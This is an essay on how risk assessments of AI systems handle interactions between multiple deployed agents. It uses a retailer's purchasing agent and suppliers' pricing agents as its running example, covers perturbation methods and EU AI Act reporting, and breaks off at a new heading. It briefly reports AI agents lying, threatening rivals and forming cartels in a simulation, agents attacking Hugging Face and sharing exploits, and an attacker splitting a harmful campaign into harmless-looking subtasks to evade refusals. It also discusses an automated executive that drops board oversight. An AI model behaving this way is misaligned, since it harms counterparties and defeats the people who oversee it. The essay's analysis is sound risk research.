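# Modelling interactions between multiple deployed AI systems in risk assessment

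## What a risk model of one AI system leaves out

Risk assessment of an AI system means working out what harm the system could cause, how likely that harm is and how bad it would be. Governments increasingly ask for it. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 both call on the developers of the most advanced AI to assess large-scale risks, but *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) notes that these laws leave the method mostly open. In practice, an assessor usually looks at one system. But deployed systems send each other messages, draw on the same resources, descend from the same models and supply each other's training data, and a group of them can cause harm that nobody would predict by examining each system separately. People who work on AI risk disagree about when an assessor can ignore the other systems, when small corrections for them are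 enough, and when the whole group has to be modelled.

### Hazard, path, likelihood, severity

A risk model is an explicit account of how a system could cause harm, how likely each path to that harm is and how bad the outcome would be. The practice draws heavily on nuclear engineering. The Reactor Safety Study, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975, broke reactor failure down into smaller events, gave each one a probability and combined these into an estimate for the whole.

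In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) apply risk modelling to AI. They draw on Kaplan and Garrick (1981), who described a risk as a triplet of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences. A risk model is then a list of triplets (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ), and if all the consequences can be measured on one scale, the expected harm is the sum of pᵢ × xᵢ. A scenario starts with a hazard, the source of the risk, and ends in a harm. In between are the conditions the hazard needs, the intermediate events and the safeguards that may hold or fail.

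A retailer might let an AI agent buy its stock. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system in which a large language model plans how to make progress on a task, acts through its tools, observes the result and repeats the cycle. The retailer's purchasing agent reads sales forecasts, writes to suppliers, negotiates quantity and price, and signs contracts up to some limit. One of the suppliers also uses an agent, a pricing agent that quotes prices and decides how much to lower them.

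Businesses already do much of this. Fortune (2021) described how software from the start-up Pactum negotiated for companies such as Walmart over the many contracts too small to justify a human negotiator's time. Liang and Xu report in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) that by 2026 Walmart was using Pactum's language-model agents across thousands of suppliers, and the program FishBargain was haggling for individual sellers on the marketplace Xianyu.

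A risk model of the purchasing agent alone might include the hazard that the agent can bind the retailer to a contract that no person has read. In this scenario, the agent misjudges demand and accepts a deal that loses money, the retailer's automatic profit check misses the mistake, and the retailer bears the loss. If, to use invented figures, the agent conducts 10,000 negotiations a year, one in 200 ends in a bad deal, the check misses one bad deal in ten, and the average loss is $2,000, the expected loss is $10,000 a year.

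The uncertain figure here is the one in 200. It needs to be measured, which requires a counterparty.

### Where the boundary runs

The boundary of a risk model separates what the modeller allows to vary from what they hold fixed or leave out. An isolated model has one AI system inside the boundary. The other systems may be absent, as when a tester gives the purchasing agent a printed price list, or they may be present but unable to react, as when the tester replays the supplier's offers from last year. Replaying old offers is better than nothing, but the supplier made them in response to last year's buyer, not the agent being tested.

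Liang and Xu have some evidence on how much this matters. They ran 9,840 negotiations between language models over a quantity of goods and a payment, in which the buyer had private information about demand. Buyers running on Google's Gemini models took about half of the gains from trade when the seller was the same model (44 to 54%, depending on the model's size class). Buyers running on the strongest Gemini model took 67% against sellers running on other companies' models.

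The experimenters removed the approval rules and human sign-offs that surround real purchasing systems, and the degree of patience they wrote into the prompts explained 90% of the variation in the split of the gains in their experiment. A smaller share of the gains is also not in itself a harm. Still, if a retailer had tested its buyer only against a copy of that buyer, the figure in its risk model would have applied to that pairing and not to the buyer in general.

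Under official guidance, a risk assessment covers somewhat more than the model itself. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI concerns models, not the systems that contain them, and the European Commission describes it as relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Its signatories nevertheless recognise that an assessment should consider, where reasonably foreseeable, the system architecture, other software the model may be integrated into, and the computing resources available to it. These are all things the model runs on or inside, so they don't include a separate AI system that it interacts with, such as a supplier's pricing agent.

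A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) say that assessors can be tempted to define a context narrower than the one in which the system will run, because this makes the argument easier to complete. The paper's framework treats hazards from interactions between systems as a separate domain of assessment, and the paper cites a taxonomy of multi-agent risks by Hammond and colleagues (2025) on how hard such hazards are to predict by studying each system in isolation.

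But modellers also have a legitimate reason to limit a model to one system, because the number of possible dependencies grows faster than the number of systems. Jackson and colleagues point out the same problem with parameters: a model with five has ten pairs that might depend on each other, and a model with ten has forty-five. Most modellers assume that the parameters are independent, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. If a retailer runs one agent and each of its forty suppliers runs a pricing agent, there are 41 agents and 820 pairs. Bayesian networks, a standard tool for representing dependence between events, cannot contain loops unless the modeller extends them. Haggling between agents creates a loop because each offer depends on the last counter-offer.

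Jackson and colleagues warn that leaving out interactions between agents can lead to overestimates of risk as well as underestimates. In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) argues that test designers often treat an agent as a single point of failure, when in use it may check someone else's work. Even a mediocre checker reduces risk if its mistakes differ from those of whoever it checks. Radpour's example is people working with an AI system in a laboratory, but the reasoning also applies to a retailer that runs a separate agent to audit its contracts, as long as the auditing and purchasing agents do not share blind spots.

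### Four routes across the boundary

Coupling means any way one AI system changes the behaviour or effects of another, and how strong that change is. Other systems can affect the retailer's risk model in four of these ways.

The most obvious omission is the messages between agents. What the pricing agent writes to the purchasing agent changes what the purchasing agent does next, and the words matter as well as the numbers. When Liang and Xu restricted the agents to numeric offers, the buyer's share of the gains rose from 41.9% to 51.3% for GPT-5-mini, while results for two of the Gemini models shifted in the sellers' favour. A test that represents the supplier only as a list of prices would miss this effect.

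Agents can also affect each other without communicating, through an environment or resource they share. Suppose the retailer needs one consignment of chairs and sets five copies of its purchasing agent to bargain with five suppliers at once. Each copy behaves correctly and gets a fair price, but the retailer ends up with two or three consignments. According to *Parallelism or Concession?* (2026), parallel negotiations improve the chance of finding an acceptable seller, but agreements reached at nearly the same time can leave a buyer with several commitments for a single purchase. The paper proposes a common price cap and a component that completes at most one binding transaction. These controls apply to the whole group of agents, and inspecting a single copy would not show the need for them.

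Shared resources may currently be the most common way for AI agents to interact inside companies. Reid and colleagues consulted firms in several industries and found in mid-2026 that few were deliberately connecting agents across business functions, but that agents working for different employees could interact through the same documents, calendars and codebases.

AI systems with a common origin can fail together without any contact between them. Two competing retailers may rent purchasing agents from the same vendor. If the agent misreads a certain delivery clause, it does so for both, and both run short of stock in the same week. Reid and colleagues observe that a flaw in one design can repeat identically across every running copy, which has no parallel in a workforce of people who think for themselves. Each retailer's estimate of its own risk may be good, but multiplying the two estimates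 would greatly underestimate the chance of a shortage at both.

A training link exists where the outputs or behaviour of one system alter how another system is trained. Suppose the supplier records its negotiations and trains the next version of its pricing agent on them. If the purchasing agent tends to give way in the fourth round, the new pricing agent may learn to wait until then. Testing the two current agents would not reveal this problem, because the new pricing agent does not exist yet.

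### The assumption that one system matters at a time

*Risk Map of AI Systems* (2020), by Vojtěch Kovařík and Jan Kulveit, describes the premise of modelling an AI system in isolation. It represents all possible AI systems as points in a space, with similar systems close together, and scores each point from 0 to 10 for "immediate harmfulness", meaning how bad the system's present effects are. Colouring the points by score produces a map of safe and dangerous regions, which research gradually reveals.

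Colouring a point requires one number for one system. Kovařík and Kulveit say that when several systems are active, it might be difficult or impossible to tell which bad effects come from which system. They therefore assume that only one system matters at any given time, and they give three alternative reasons why this might hold: one system may matter more than all the others together, its effects may be separable from those of the others, or an analyst may view all the systems as a single super-system.

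These reasons hold under very different conditions. The purchasing agent outweighs everything else only if the retailer's losses would be about the same whichever pricing agent it dealt with. That could happen when the retailer is a small supplier's only customer, because the retailer can name its price and the supplier's agent can only accept or refuse. The claim can be tested, at least in principle, by swapping the pricing agent and checking whether the losses change. But size in the market is not enough to show that the claim holds, because a supplier with one per cent of the retailer's spending may be the one whose agent misstates an allergen.

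In *AI risk model*, Sotala (2016) asked the same question about AI development as a whole, focusing on systems powerful enough to threaten humanity. A single AI might outweigh the rest for a while if it depended on a breakthrough that rivals could not easily reproduce or on hardware that few could afford, or if regulation kept most developers out. Sotala thought competition among developers made such a lead unlikely to last.

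Separable effects are a different requirement, which allows the pricing agent to be important as long as the harm due to the purchasing agent stays the same whatever the pricing agent does. Fixed public prices would nearly guarantee this, but bargaining does not. If the two agents settle on $12 for an item that the retailer can sell for $11, one can blame the purchasing agent for giving way too soon or the pricing agent for pushing too hard, and the logs will be consistent with either view. Reid and colleagues describe assigning responsibility as a matter of record keeping when there is one agent, but write that when there are several, some outcomes have no single point of failure. The same difficulty led Kovařík and Kulveit to make their assumption, so separability cannot be taken for granted.

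In theory, a risk model can always treat the two agents as one system, so that it includes their bargaining. But someone must still be able to examine both agents, and Reid and colleagues find that an organisation can do this only where it governs every agent involved. The retailer cannot inspect its supplier's agent. There is also no natural place to draw the combined system's boundary, since the supplier sells to other retailers whose agents influence the same prices. Sotala made a related observation that whether AIs sharing goals and information are many systems or one is a question of degree. The option of combining the agents is also an odd reason to model only a single AI system, because anyone who combines them is already modelling the group.

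Kovařík and Kulveit do not claim that their assumption is accurate, and the first item on their list of the map's inaccuracies is that more than one system runs at a time. They also suggest that a point on the map might better represent a system together with its environment, since the world changes even when nobody deploys anything new. They wanted a simple picture to help people locate their disagreements about AI, and a false assumption does little harm to that purpose. It may do much more harm when people use a number from a model of one system in isolation to decide whether to deploy that system.

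People disagree about how much a risk model of one AI system leaves out. Some would assess one system at a time because they think the isolated model captures most of the risk that anyone can estimate and act on. Others would start with the isolated model and add interactions between systems as successively smaller corrections, stopping when the corrections no longer matter. A third group would assess all the systems together because they think interactions can create or remove so much of the harm that no sum of separate models can capture it, however carefully corrected.

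## The case for assessing one system at a time

Assessors can favour examining AI systems one at a time while accepting that other systems may be harmful, because much of their case is practical. An assessment of one system identifies something a particular company can change, and assessors can finish it before the system is out of date. They also make a more ambitious argument that when several AI systems cause harm together, at least one of them usually had a fault that a good test of that system alone would have found.

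### A company that can fix the fault

Suppose the retailer's purchasing agent signs a ruinous contract after a long exchange with a supplier's pricing agent. The retailer may never learn from the logs which agent was more to blame. It can't control the supplier's agent, but it can lower its own agent's signing limit or have the vendor retrain it, and it can use a risk model of the purchasing agent to find out which would save more money. A model of both agents might describe the loss better but still leave the retailer with the same two options.

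Experts tend to place responsibility with whoever builds the system. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks from AI. The experts judged responsibility by who can address a risk, who ought to, and whose failure to act lets the harm happen. They put the most responsibility on developers of general-purpose AI and on governments, regulators and standards bodies, although they thought users and the public had the most to lose. But the survey measures opinion, and one of the five risks the experts rated most severe was competition between developers, which no developer can end alone.

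European enforcement also focuses on individual companies. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has had the power to request documents from providers of general-purpose models, run evaluations, demand corrections and issue fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). National authorities deal with other AI systems in their own countries. Under the EU's code of practice, each provider must decide who within the company oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors its management, and who provides assurance, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). It must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power.

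Attribution can be quick even when several agents are involved. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that five days later OpenAI revealed that the attack came from agents built on two of its models, which had acted in unanticipated ways during an internal evaluation.

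OpenAI was running those agents itself, though. If one of the two models had belonged to a rival, each company might have had only part of the information. A regulator can also know whom to hold responsible for an attack without knowing how likely the attack was. It can hold OpenAI responsible for its agents and still require OpenAI to assess them as a group.

### Tests that other people can repeat

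Test results are easier to reproduce and explain when one system is tested and everything else is frozen. If a tester finds that the purchasing agent signs a bad deal in one negotiation out of 200, another laboratory can run the same negotiations and should get about the same rate. If the rate doubles after the vendor releases a new version, the new version is the likely cause. In a test against forty live pricing agents, the rate may also double because a supplier changed its software.

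A controlled comparison can trace a group's bad behaviour to one model. Vending-Bench Arena is a simulation in which AI agents run competing vending businesses. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, an August 2026 post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson writes that Anthropic's Claude lied, threatened rivals, formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds in the simulation. Anthropic blamed two parts of Claude's training, one specific to business and one meant to help it resist hostile agents. When Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.8 without them, the behaviour disappeared.

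Cartels are a clear example of collective harm, and Anthropic removed these by changing a single model. But they appeared in a test with several agents, so the case supports repairing systems one at a time more than it supports testing them one at a time. It also suggests that a repeatable test needs control over all the agents in it, which is easier with one agent but possible with several.

Nobody can test every combination of agents that a system might meet. If each of the retailer's forty suppliers chooses one of five pricing agents, there are 5⁴⁰ possible combinations, or about 9 × 10²⁷, and any update to an agent changes the list. An assessor who had to test them all would never approve anything. But this doesn't show that testing a system alone gives the right answer.

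The case for assessing one system at a time is stronger when the risk estimate is coarse. Wisakanto and colleagues recommend placing likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, because advanced AI has too little history of failure to support precise probabilities. Suppose the retailer's band for expected losses runs from $3,000 to $30,000 a year. The estimate from its isolated model is $10,000, which would stay in that band if interactions doubled or halved it, so leaving them out would not change the band. If interactions multiplied the loss by ten, it would be $100,000, well outside the band, and the retailer could not tell this from the isolated model.

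### Christiano's reply to Critch

An AI system is aligned, in the usual sense, if it tries to do what the people it works for want. In March 2021, the AI researcher Andrew Critch published *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which contains several stories in which humanity dies out because of AI although "no single source of human or automated agency is the cause". In one, companies hand their management over to AI and trade more and more with each other, until they form a self-sustaining "production web" that uses up the land, water and oxygen people need.

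Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, replied in the comments that the story is dangerous exactly to the extent that the individual systems are misaligned. He asked how a company could stop benefiting its shareholders if every machine in it were trying to benefit them. The machines in the story still get their factories and electricity, so aligned machines would put the same effort into securing food and oxygen if these were desperately short.

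Critch pointed to competition, since a company that keeps human values in view may lose to one that only tries to grow. Christiano thought this pressure was far too weak. He estimated that someone who saves 95% of their income when the average is 99% would lose about half their share of the world's wealth by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. (If wealth grows in proportion to the saving rate, the loss is nearer a third, which strengthens his point.) He saw no reason why looking after people should cost enough to decide who wins.

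Critch then described an automated chief executive whose board regularly meets it to keep it on course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the executive to carry on without them. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they never reach an agreement. Critch considers this executive highly aligned because it does what the board told it to, but Christiano considers it a standard example of misalignment. In his view, it keeps the board happy with each decision while moving further from what the board really wants.

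Critch also objected to treating alignment as a yes-or-no property. A figure of 0.9999 looks close to 1, but multiplied by itself a million times it is practically zero. Christiano was willing to discuss degrees of alignment, but he objected that the systems in the story know they could do something much better for the people they serve and don't care.

I think much of this comes down to how demanding the test of the single system is.

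Testers can find the fault in Critch's executive without modelling any other company if they look at what the executive does when it is in a hurry and nobody is checking. They would miss the fault if they asked the board whether it approves of each decision. Christiano's argument therefore supports assessing systems in isolation only where assessors test for this kind of behaviour.

Aligned systems might still cause a disaster by bargaining badly, and Christiano agreed that alignment does not automatically make a system good at bargaining. Another commenter imagined military AI systems that sincerely serve their governments but overrate their own competence, make hair-trigger commitments and start a war that nobody can stop. Carl Shulman, who largely sided with Christiano, doubted that leaders would irreversibly delegate such decisions to systems so bad at forecasting the result. Even in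 this scenario, a tester could look for overconfidence in each system separately.

Shulman thought that reasonably good alignment of individual systems would remove most of the risk. But he also named competitive pressure as the main reason why anyone would give poorly aligned systems enough freedom to cause a catastrophe. If he was right about both, a developer can reasonably concentrate on one system, because that is the best place to fix poor alignment. But the probability that poor alignment does any damage depends on the developer's competitors, so an assessor estimating that probability has to consider them too.

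The attack on Hugging Face offers some support to each side. The agents shared exploits on a message board, and Anderson thinks they were unlikely to discover the board unless they were already exploring ways to cheat on their task. That fits Christiano's view that the fault comes first. But Anderson also thinks the public evidence suggests that contact with the other agents made the misbehaviour worse.

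### When a test of one system gives an upper bound

An assessment of one system in isolation can be inaccurate and still safe to rely on, provided it never underestimates the harm. Let H(a, e) be the harm when system a runs among other systems e, and let e₀ be the test conditions. The harm found in the test, H(a, e₀), is an upper bound if H(a, e) ≤ H(a, e₀) for every e that could occur in use.

Testing one system alone will not understate the harm if the other systems can only reduce it. Suppose a retailer adds an auditing agent that can only block contracts before anyone signs them. If the retailer counts only losses from bad contracts, the auditor cannot increase them, so a test without the auditor will not understate them. The test could understate the harm if blocked contracts leave shelves empty, or if staff stop reading contracts because they trust the auditor.

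The bound also holds if the test gives the system the worst inputs that others could supply. Testers search for the message that makes the purchasing agent do the most damage, rather than replaying a typical supplier's offers. If a pricing agent can affect the outcome only by sending messages, and the search covers every message it could send, then no real pricing agent can cause more damage than the worst case in the test.

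Testers can try only the messages they think of, and a pricing agent may find a worse one. A hard limit is more dependable. If the ordering software rejects every contract above $20,000, no message can make the agent sign a larger one. But over 10,000 negotiations a year, that limit still allows commitments of $200 million, 20,000 times the expected loss of $10,000. This bound is safe but too loose to help the retailer decide whether to use the agent.

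The bound fails when another system adds a capability. Suppose the purchasing agent could fill in only one standard order form per deal during the test, so it had to turn down a $60,000 order. The retailer later connects it to an agent that drafts contracts, which splits the order into three contracts of $20,000. Each contract is within the limit, but the retailer still owes $60,000 in total. No supplier message could have produced this result in the test, because the purchasing agent could not split an order.

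Another system can also create an opportunity for harm. The purchasing agent may habitually ask for a higher limit when a negotiation stalls. This is harmless while the agent is alone, since there is nobody to grant the request, and testers may not even record it. Once the finance department installs an agent that grants routine requests, the purchasing agent gets its limit raised.

Attackers have already divided work this way. According to Anderson, the hacking group GTG-1002 had Claude break a cyber-espionage campaign into harmless-looking subtasks, then had other Claude agents carry them out. A test of whether a single agent refuses an openly harmful request would have underestimated what the group could do with several agents.

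Supporters of isolated testing can repair the bound by retesting the agent with whatever the others would have added, such as the drafting tool and a higher limit. For some tasks, a bigger budget may be enough. Recent results from Anthropic suggest that coordinated swarms find about as many software vulnerabilities as agents working independently, after adjusting for the amount of text processed. Anderson cautions that coordination probably helps more in a real attack, because many agents can act before the defenders respond and agents can tell each other what to look for.

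This repair depends on a list of what other systems might contribute, and someone has to study those systems to write it. The retailer can study the agents it installs itself, but it will find it much harder to study agents that its suppliers will install next year.

### What assessors do at present

The framework of Wisakanto and colleagues starts from a single system. An assessor looks for hazards in the system's capabilities, its knowledge of particular domains and its affordances, meaning what its surroundings allow it to do. The assessor then traces paths from these features to harm in society, working both forwards and backwards, and enters the estimates in a report card. The paths can involve other AI systems, since they include effects that spread and grow through connected systems.

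The framework's starting point does not justify treating AI systems like parts of a power grid. Engineers can combine the failure rates of generators and transformers because they know how the parts connect. Wisakanto and colleagues warn that AI systems can create failure paths that do not appear in any standard diagram of events. If that is true of one system, an assessor should be wary of multiplying the failure rates of several systems to estimate the group's risk.

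Developers mostly test single agents and report the results in system cards, the documents they publish alongside new models. As of late August 2026, the only exceptions Anderson knew of were Vending-Bench Arena and some basic tests, in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, of what several agents can do together. He accepts that testing one agent might in theory bring out the same worrying behaviour, but says it cannot show how a larger swarm would develop or what the swarm could do.

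The EU's code of practice takes in more context, because the assessment includes the foreseeable software around a model. That would cover the drafting agent if the provider could expect customers to connect one. But the provider of one model is still responsible for the assessment, and may know very little about the agents that other companies build.

### The dispute over Article 73

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. The European Commission published draft guidelines on this duty in September 2025 and invited comments until 7 November (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

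Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (January 2026) object in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* that the draft guidelines assume one system and one event behind each incident. They point to Germany's fuel market, where prices rose after pricing algorithms began reacting to each other without explicit coordination. They want the guidelines to recognise that unexpected behaviour can come from interaction between AI systems and that harm can build up over many events. They also want a confidential way for users, researchers and whistleblowers to report incidents.

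Defenders of single-system reporting have a good reply in the Act's definition of a serious incident, which covers an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" one of the listed harms. This wording does not require the system to be the only cause. Suppose two companies' AI systems manage demand on the same electricity grid, each overreacts to the other, and a hospital loses power. On this reading, both providers have to report, and the authorities can combine the reports. If the duty to report applied to the interaction instead, each provider could wait for the other to report it.

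But a provider has to know there is something to report, and each of these companies may see only that its own system responded to a change in load as intended. A confidential reporting channel for outsiders would help more than a broader definition of cause. The critics' request about unexpected behaviour also looks easy to grant, since the draft already lists "unexpected behaviors" as an example of an incident or malfunction, according to Hunton's *European Commission Opens Consultation on EU AI Act Serious Incident Guidance*.

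The fuel market is a harder case, because prices can rise there while every algorithm works as its owner intended. It may also fall outside Article 73. Apart from AI in regulated products, systems are high-risk only if they are meant for use in one of the eight areas listed in National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines*. These include critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement. Neither setting fuel prices nor buying chairs for a retailer obviously belongs to any of them.

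The criticism concerns a draft, which the Commission may still change. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* covers guidelines from 2026 on high-risk classification, general-purpose AI and transparency, but none on Article 73. It also reports that the Digital Omnibus, a law amending the Act, postponed the obligations on high-risk systems to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for safety components in products. Article 73 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but it may have little practical effect until those obligations apply.

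Providers of general-purpose models have a separate reporting duty. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, those whose models pose systemic risk have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider the attack reportable under the Act but warn that future incidents may not be. Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by November the Commission was questioning both OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. In the Hugging Face case, at least, OpenAI did not have to work out which company should report, because the agents were its own.

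## The case for starting with one system and adding the others as corrections

An assessor who has a good risk model of the retailer's purchasing agent can keep using it when other companies run agents too. They can estimate how much the other agents would change the model's result and add that amount. The change will have further effects, but if it is small, these should be smaller still, and at some point the assessor can stop correcting for them. Physicists and ecologists both use this method, and they know a fair amount about when it fails.

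### How perturbation theory works

Physicists call the method perturbation theory. It requires a real problem that differs only slightly from one they can solve exactly. For example, if the Earth and the Sun were alone in space, the Earth would move around the Sun in an ellipse that astronomers can calculate exactly. The other planets also pull on the Earth, and nobody has a comparably simple formula for the paths of three or more bodies. But Jupiter, the heaviest planet, has only about a thousandth of the Sun's mass, so astronomers can start with the ellipse and add Jupiter's effect afterwards.

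To get the first correction, the astronomer works out how Jupiter would pull on the Earth if both planets had stayed on their undisturbed ellipses. This is slightly wrong because the pull moves both planets, so for the second correction the astronomer recalculates the pull from the corrected positions. If ε stands for the small quantity, here about 0.001, the answer has the form

x = x₀ + εx₁ + ε²x₂ + …

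where x₀ solves the easy problem and each later term follows from the earlier ones. If x₁ and x₂ are about as large as x₀, the first correction changes the answer by about a thousandth and the second by about a millionth.

Sometimes x₁ is much larger than that. Jupiter orbits the Sun five times in nearly the time Saturn takes to orbit twice, so the two planets keep passing each other at almost the same places, and the effects of their small pulls on each other build up for centuries before reversing.

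Herbert Simon thought that scientists in many fields relied on the same idea. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), he notes that calculations in quantum mechanics often treat weak interactions as disturbances to a system of strong ones. His other example is a thin gas, whose molecules hardly affect each other, so a physicist can treat them as independent. In a denser gas, the interactions are still weak but no longer negligible, and the physicist needs a second approximation that includes them.

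### Forty-one retailers and two cents

A simple linear model shows how this could work for AI agents. It is only an illustration, and all its numbers are invented.

Suppose several retailers each run a copy of the same purchasing agent, which would lose $10,000 a year if it were the only one in the market. When one agent overpays, suppliers quote that price to the other agents, which then overpay a little too. For every dollar one agent loses, each of the others loses two cents.

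Let hᵢ be the yearly loss of agent i, bᵢ its loss in isolation, and Aᵢⱼ the extra loss to agent i for every dollar that agent j loses. Then

h = b + Ah

where h and b are lists with one entry per agent, and A is a table (a matrix) of all the couplings. Since h appears on both sides, one can replace the h on the right with b + Ah, and then do so again and again:

h = b + Ab + AAb + AAAb + …

The first term is the isolated model. Ab is the loss that reaches each agent directly from the isolated losses of the others. AAb is the loss that arrives in two steps, including any that returns to the agent where it began.

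With n identical agents, each loses two cents for every dollar lost by each of the n − 1 others, for a total of r = 0.02(n − 1). The loss per agent is then b(1 + r + r² + …), which equals b/(1 − r) if r is below 1.

| Agents | r | Isolated estimate | With the first correction | With all corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | $10,000 | $10,200 | $10,204 |
| 11 | 0.20 | $10,000 | $12,000 | $12,500 |
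| 41 | 0.80 | $10,000 | $18,000 | $50,000 |
| 51 | 1.00 | $10,000 | $20,000 | no finite value |

So the same coupling multiplies the loss by 1.02 when there are two agents, by 1.25 when there are 11 and by 5 when there are 41. A retailer that reports its expected losses in a band from $3,000 to $30,000 can safely ignore the other agents in the first two cases. In the third, the isolated estimate and the first correction (a multiple of 1.8) both wrongly put the loss in this band.

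When the agents are identical, the isolated estimate is too low by a fraction r of the full loss, and the first correction reduces this shortfall to r². With 11 agents, the shortfall drops from 20% to 4%. With 41, it drops from 80% to 64%, and an assessor would need ten corrections to get within 10% of the full loss. If the agents differ but the absolute values of the couplings into any one of them add up to at most r, the error without corrections is at most r/(1 − r) times the largest isolated loss. After the first correction, it is at most r²/(1 − r) times that loss.

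With 51 agents, each dollar of loss causes another dollar of loss in the next round, so the corrections never shrink. Real losses would eventually stop growing because retailers would go bankrupt or switch off their agents, but the linear model includes neither possibility.

### The spectral radius

When the agents are not identical, the spectral radius of A takes the place of r. If A is applied repeatedly to a pattern of losses, the pattern eventually grows or shrinks by about the same factor per round, on average. The spectral radius is the largest factor that any starting pattern can produce, which equals the largest absolute value of the eigenvalues of A. The corrections are certain to add up to a finite answer only if the spectral radius is below 1.

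Ecologists use the same equation for species that eat, help or compete with each other. In *How collectively integrated are ecological communities?*, Zelnik, Galiana and colleagues (2024) write it as N = K + AN, where K is each species' abundance on its own, N is its abundance in the community, and A is the matrix of interactions between species. They propose the spectral radius of A as a measure of how far a community is more than a loose collection of species. A low value means only short chains of influence matter, so an ecologist can study a species and its near neighbours. Above 1, chains of any length matter, and adding them up one by one no longer works.

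The spectral radius depends on loops. Suppose an agent that drafts contracts adds $5 to the purchasing agent's losses for every $1 of its own, while the purchasing agent has no effect on the drafting agent. The coupling is strong, but the spectral radius is zero because there is no loop. The series ends after one correction, and the answer is exact. If every dollar of the purchasing agent's losses also added c dollars to the drafting agent's, the spectral radius would be √(5c), and the series would stop converging once c reached 20 cents.

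The series can also diverge when the system is stable. Suppose a retailer whose isolated loss is $10,000 adds an auditing agent that prevents $2 of losses for every $1 that gets through. The remaining loss h satisfies h = 10,000 − 2h, so it is $3,333. But an assessor who starts with the isolated loss and adds corrections gets 10,000 − 20,000 + 40,000 − 80,000 and so on, which does not converge. Zelnik and colleagues describe the same effect in a model of a consumer and its resource, which has a stable equilibrium however large the spectral radius is. A spectral radius above 1 therefore means that the series diverges, and the assessor has to look at the signs of the couplings to find out whether the system is also unstable. If every coupling increases harm, as with the 51 retailers, it is.

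### What the assessor gains

The main advantage of the perturbation approach is that it needs few measurements. If each of forty suppliers could use any of five pricing agents, nobody could test every combination. But if the suppliers' effects roughly add up, the assessor can test the purchasing agent against one supplier at a time, with each pricing agent. That takes 200 tests, which is a lot of work, but a company could do it.

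The first few corrections also give some warning that they may fall short. For the 41 retailers, the first correction is 0.8 times the isolated loss and the second is 0.64 times. The second is 80% of the first, so the corrections are shrinking slowly. If they keep shrinking at this rate, the total is 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5 times the isolated loss, which is correct. If the agents differed from each other, the ratio would vary from step to step and the estimate would be rougher. Even so, an assessor who calculates two corrections is much less likely to be misled than one who stops after the first because it brings the estimate to $18,000.

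The isolated model also remains useful. Each retailer can keep improving its own b, and the assessor can see how much of the total comes from b and how much from the couplings. A single simulation of the whole market would produce a total without this breakdown, unless someone ran it many times with different agents removed.

### Rooms in a building

The starting problem can contain more than one agent. Ando and Simon (1961), in *Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems*, studied what they called nearly decomposable systems, which fall into groups with strong links within each group and weak links between groups.

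Their example is a building whose outside walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms insulate well but not perfectly, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first, the temperature varies from cubicle to cubicle. A few hours later, the cubicles in any one room have almost the same temperature, but the rooms may still differ a lot. After several days, the whole building is at nearly one temperature.

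In a matrix of the rates of heat flow between cubicles, listed room by room, the large numbers all lie in square blocks along the diagonal, and every other entry is zero or smaller than some small ε. Simon states that each group in such a system behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only through some aggregate in the long run. After the first few hours, one thermometer per room is therefore enough. *Proof of the Simon-Ando Theorem* cites later works in which Courtois analysed the errors for systems that change at random and applied the theory to queues and computers.

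A retailer's forecasting, purchasing and auditing agents might exchange messages all day, while agents at other companies affect them mostly through market prices. An assessor could model the retailer's agents together and represent the rest of the market by an average price. Suppose there are 40 agents in eight companies of five, with a coupling of 0.1 between agents in the same company and 0.001 between agents in different companies. In the full model, interactions multiply each agent's loss by 1.77. Modelling each agent alone gives a multiplier of 1, which is 44% too low. Modelling each company alone gives 1.67, which is 6% too low, and adding one correction for the other companies raises it to 1.76.

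Simon admits that very few possible systems are nearly decomposable, but he thinks that those found in nature often are, and that systems in which everything affects everything else about equally are much rarer there. If the same is true of AI agents, the 41 retailers, which are all coupled equally, are an unfairly hard case.

I doubt that Simon's argument carries over so easily to AI agents. He expected limited interaction among people partly because a person can hold only one conversation at a time, but an AI purchasing agent can run in thousands of copies, each talking to a different supplier. Simon also found an exception in the economy, where consumption is strongly linked to most other parts. The models that agents run on may be a similar exception, since one update to a widely used model can simultaneously change the agents in every company that uses it.

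The short-run result also holds only for a limited time, because heat does get through the walls. An assessor can ignore slow effects such as retraining when approving a system for a week of trading, but not when approving it for three years. Whether repeated retraining settles down depends on separate conditions.

### Large ecosystems and random signs

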